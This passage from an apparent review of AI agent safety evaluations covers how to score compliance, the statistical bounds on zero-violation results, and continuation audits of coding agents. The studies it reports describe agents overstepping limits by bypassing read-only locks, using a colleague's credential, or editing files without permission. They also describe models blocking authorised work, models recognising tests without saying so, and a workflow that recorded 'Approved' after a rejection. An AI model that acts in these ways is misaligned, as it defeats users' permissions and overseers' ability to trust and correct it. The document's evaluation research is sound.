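An inaccurate report isn't always a lie, though. Under the grading rules in *DecepEval* (2026), a truthful "blocked" or "incomplete" counts as honest, and a grader can't infer deception from a failed hidden test unless the agent had seen evidence of the problem. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) records cheating separately from whether the agent disclosed it, kept silent or misrepresented the work. It would be useful to separate workarounds from how agents report them in the same way.

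### Why one compliance rate misleads

Suppose a tester runs 20 pairs with two agents. Agent A always continues and agent B always stops. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials respected, out of 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Permitted tasks completed after a fault, out of 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Compliance rate after denials | 0% | 100% |
| All 40 runs handled correctly | 50% | 50% |
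| Discrimination (points) | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs with both halves right | 0 | 0 |

B has a perfect compliance rate, although it is useless. A third agent that respected 18 denials and completed 17 permitted tasks would rank below B on compliance, with a rate of 90%. Its discrimination, as Lian and colleagues define it, would be 75 points, and it would get at least 15 pairs right.

The mix of cases also affects the overall score. If the test had 90 faults and 10 denials, agent A would break no rule in 90% of its runs, and a careless evaluator could call it "90% compliant" even though it ignored every denial. Reporting the results for faults and denials separately prevents this.

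Agents can reach nearly the same combined score in different ways. In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% of pairs right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, the two best results among 17 models. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4% of those it shouldn't, while Claude completed 76.5% and declined 79.0%. A company worried about unauthorised payments would probably prefer Claude, but couldn't tell this from the combined scores alone.

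### How little zero violations can prove

An agent that commits no violations in a short test may still commit them fairly often. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. When a test finds no violations in n runs, the upper end of the range is:

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

| Runs without a violation | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
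| 10 | 28% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | 1% |

An agent that breaks the rule more than a quarter of the time can still produce ten clean runs. Deng and colleagues saw no denied effects in 100 rejections for each model, and could still only put the upper limit on each model's rate at 3.7%. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model hid no failures in 36 runs, and uses a one-sided bound to put the rate below about 8%. Other ways of calculating these limits give slightly different results.

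The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one task mostly show how the agent behaves on that task, so adding tasks is usually more useful than adding repeats. GPT-5.4 produced no workarounds in 60 runs across three of CircumEval's four Datasette tasks, and a tester who ran only those three would have calculated an upper limit of 6% on its workaround rate. In the fourth task, the model got around the lock almost every time.

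### When finishing always earns the credit

A benchmark can also reward the wrong behavior. *Bench2Robust* (August 2026), for example, gives agents credit for switching tools after an access error, one of the nine tool failures it simulates. The error carries the HTTP code 401 or 403, which typically means that the caller hasn't proved its identity or isn't allowed in, but the benchmark handles it much like a timeout.

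The researchers also advised the agent to retry a failed tool at least once and to hand over to a person only "after exhausting retry and alternative paths". With this advice and additional training, the success rate in runs with access errors rose from 13.5% to 36.1%.

That is a real improvement within the simulation, where the errors occur at random and nobody has forbidden anything. Credentials do sometimes expire, but a real administrator's refusal can produce the same error code. The benchmark could distinguish the two by stating the reason for each access error and crediting the agent for stopping when the reason is a policy.

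*Bench2Robust* gives no reward for stopping, because such a reward might encourage agents to give up too early. Pairing each case where an action is denied with a matched case where it is permitted addresses that concern, because an agent that always stopped would gain credit in the first case and lose it in the second.

### Blocking work that was authorised

Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, measured the opposite mistake. They gave models 106 short descriptions of an agent about to act, with the evidence available at that moment, and asked whether it should proceed or wait for a person. The right answer was to proceed in 56 cases and to wait in 50. Always answering "wait" would score 47.2%, and always answering "proceed" would score 52.8%.

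Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models blocked authorised work 28.1% of the time and allowed unsafe work 1.0% of the time. In one case, all 30 combinations blocked an agent from sending debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients using a method that a legal review had called unlawful. In the matched case, 24 of the 30 blocked the agent from sending a single notice, even though signed checks confirmed its legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and due process.

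The labels are open to dispute. Three people labelled the cases independently, and their majority label matched the official one 87.7% of the time. The general finding holds under the majority's labels, which raise the rate of wrongly blocked work to 41.1%. But the evidence that models react to a case's resemblance to a famous scandal is weak, because their accuracy on real incidents was about 35 points higher than on the matched cases under the official labels, and only about 4 points higher under the majority's.

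These results differ from those of the many experiments in which agents were too willing to act, probably largely because the setting is different. A model in SteerBench-Work gives one verdict on a described action and has no task of its own to finish. In the replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 judged the attack harmful when asked about it but carried on with it while working. The same model could be an overcautious reviewer and an overeager agent, so testing it in one role is a poor substitute for testing it in the other.

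Explicit approval also seems to help. When a person had approved the action, the three models Deng and colleagues tested completed 293 of 300 cases. In most of the seven failures, the agent asked again about something the person had already approved, though in one case a price difference gave it a fair reason to ask.

### Continuing real coding sessions

Invented scenarios can look artificial, and a model that notices may behave better than usual. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, November 2026) reduces this problem by starting from real work. It uses 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. Lim and Neo took at most four sessions from each of 41 software projects and excluded any that other researchers had labelled as containing misbehaviour.

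For each session, a model chose a natural point to cut the conversation. A second model, the auditor, then continued it for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the tool results, while the model under test wrote the agent's part. Judges read the whole conversation but scored only the new part. Lim and Neo tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations, for a total of 900 audits.

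| Situation | What the judge counts | Rate across the models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service rejects the user's credential, and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's credential, or setting it up for use | 1–6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The requested change needs an edit to a file that turns out to be read-only | Trying to make the file writable, or to change its contents by another route | 87–94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |
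| The user asks only how or why, and never requests a change | Changing anything without permission | 6–31% | Kimi K3 |

The situation affected the agents' behaviour far more than the model did. A broader judge also rated how far each agent exceeded its instructions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the models' average scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53. About seven in ten audits scored 1, so most agents exceeded their instructions only slightly or not at all.

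Because a read-only error alone is ambiguous, Lim and Neo repeated the 100 locked-file audits per model with an explicit project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. The judge then flagged none of the audits for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but still flagged 13 for Kimi K3.

Most of the first two models' original behaviour evidently came from not knowing that the lock was deliberate. This doesn't explain Kimi K3's remaining cases. In one, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then reasoned that it needed to work around the rule. In another, it changed the file's permissions automatically, then reread the rule and left the contents alone. The Wilson intervals for the true rates extend up to 3.7% for the models with zero cases and from about 8% to 21% for Kimi K3.

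The design has no matched case in which the user has unlocked the file, so it can't show whether the two models that stopped would have resumed when allowed. The judge also looks for attacks on the protected file, so an agent that put equivalent code elsewhere might not be counted. In some credential audits, the agent never came across the colleague's credential, so the 1–6% is probably too low as an estimate of what agents do once they find one. It would help to report the rate for only the runs in which the agent found the credential.

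### Did the sessions seem real?

A judge compared 90 of the audits with 30 real sessions that Lim and Neo had set aside, and chose the more realistic conversation each time. The judge chose the audits 42% of the time and the original sessions they continued 43% of the time, so the added part made almost no difference. Audits that a model had invented from scratch were chosen only 29% of the time. A third of the comparison sessions contained misbehaviour, so that the judge couldn't identify the audit by misbehaviour alone.

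Lim and Neo also searched for signs that the models suspected a test. In the 900 audits, they found five cases of possible suspicion and no outright statement of it. They found possible suspicion in 1 in 100 untouched sessions. Three of the five audit cases involved the locked file, including one in which Kimi K3 raised the possibility that the lock was a "test/sandbox mechanism".

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The realism check used only ten source sessions. The tested models ran with a short imitation of Claude Code's instructions rather than in Claude Code itself, and they were continuing work that a Claude model had begun. A model might notice that the earlier messages weren't its own, and the search for suspicion didn't cover that possibility.

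### Judges that misread the mandate

Whether an action is a violation depends on what the user authorised, which can be unclear even to a person. For example, if a user starts a session by telling an agent to carry out a plan, asking a question halfway through doesn't cancel that instruction, so an edit that follows the question may be part of the plan or an unrequested change.

Lim and Neo checked ten verdicts for each situation by hand. The human reviewer agreed with the judge in all ten credential cases and in all eight locked-file cases that were clear enough to decide, but in only seven of the ten question cases. In the other three, the agent had edited comments or documents, which the reviewer didn't consider a real change. Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts because those edits counted as changes under the written rules. On the reviewer's reading, only about 55% of the positive verdicts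 in question cases would stand, and Kimi K3's 31% could fall substantially, though ten cases are too few to calculate by how much.

ScopeBench's judging model had a similar problem. It seems best to write down how to classify such borderline cases before the test, have people label a sample, and publish the rate under both a strict and a lenient reading.

### Models that recognise a test

Searching a model's writing for suspicion that it is being tested finds only the suspicion it writes down, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the count of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models suspect a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model not to mention tests in its reasoning, and its ability to infer from the prompt that it was being tested declined only slightly.

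*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested had little effect on open-weight reasoning models. In another, such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Training on documents that describe how evaluations work can also improve a model's safety scores without any mention of a test.

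Matched cases can help detect a model that is generally cautious because it suspects a test, since it should also hold back from the permitted task and complete less of it. They don't help if the model recognises the test and works out whether it is in the permitted or the forbidden case.

### Results that depend on the host

A test score depends on both the model and its host. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments on how often agents attacked systems outside their scope. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with a production host and system prompt. That figure applies to one evaluation, but it suggests that results from an unusual host can be a poor guide to how a product behaves.

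Averages can also hide the host's influence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model on 570 cases in two hosts. In 75 cases the model succeeded only in the first host, and in 59 only in the second, so the totals were close even though the outcome differed in almost a quarter of the cases. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested compliance with banking rules, one model ranked first of those tested when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% correct) but last when it had to search for the policy (82.1%).

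Some failures come from the host software rather than the agent. Deng and colleagues found that CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, recorded a person's approval after a pause but failed to resume the approved step in 336 of 672 cases. A tester who saw only the unchanged records might have concluded that the agent had stopped unnecessarily. Conversely, four of 59 public workflows for the automation tool n8n carried out the protected action after the person had clicked Reject. One of them followed its rejection branch correctly but then wrote "Approved" in the record.

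A tester can find where such errors occur by logging the person's decision, the call the model wrote, the call the host executed and the resulting change. If the model wrote the right call and the host never ran it, training the model further won't fix the problem.
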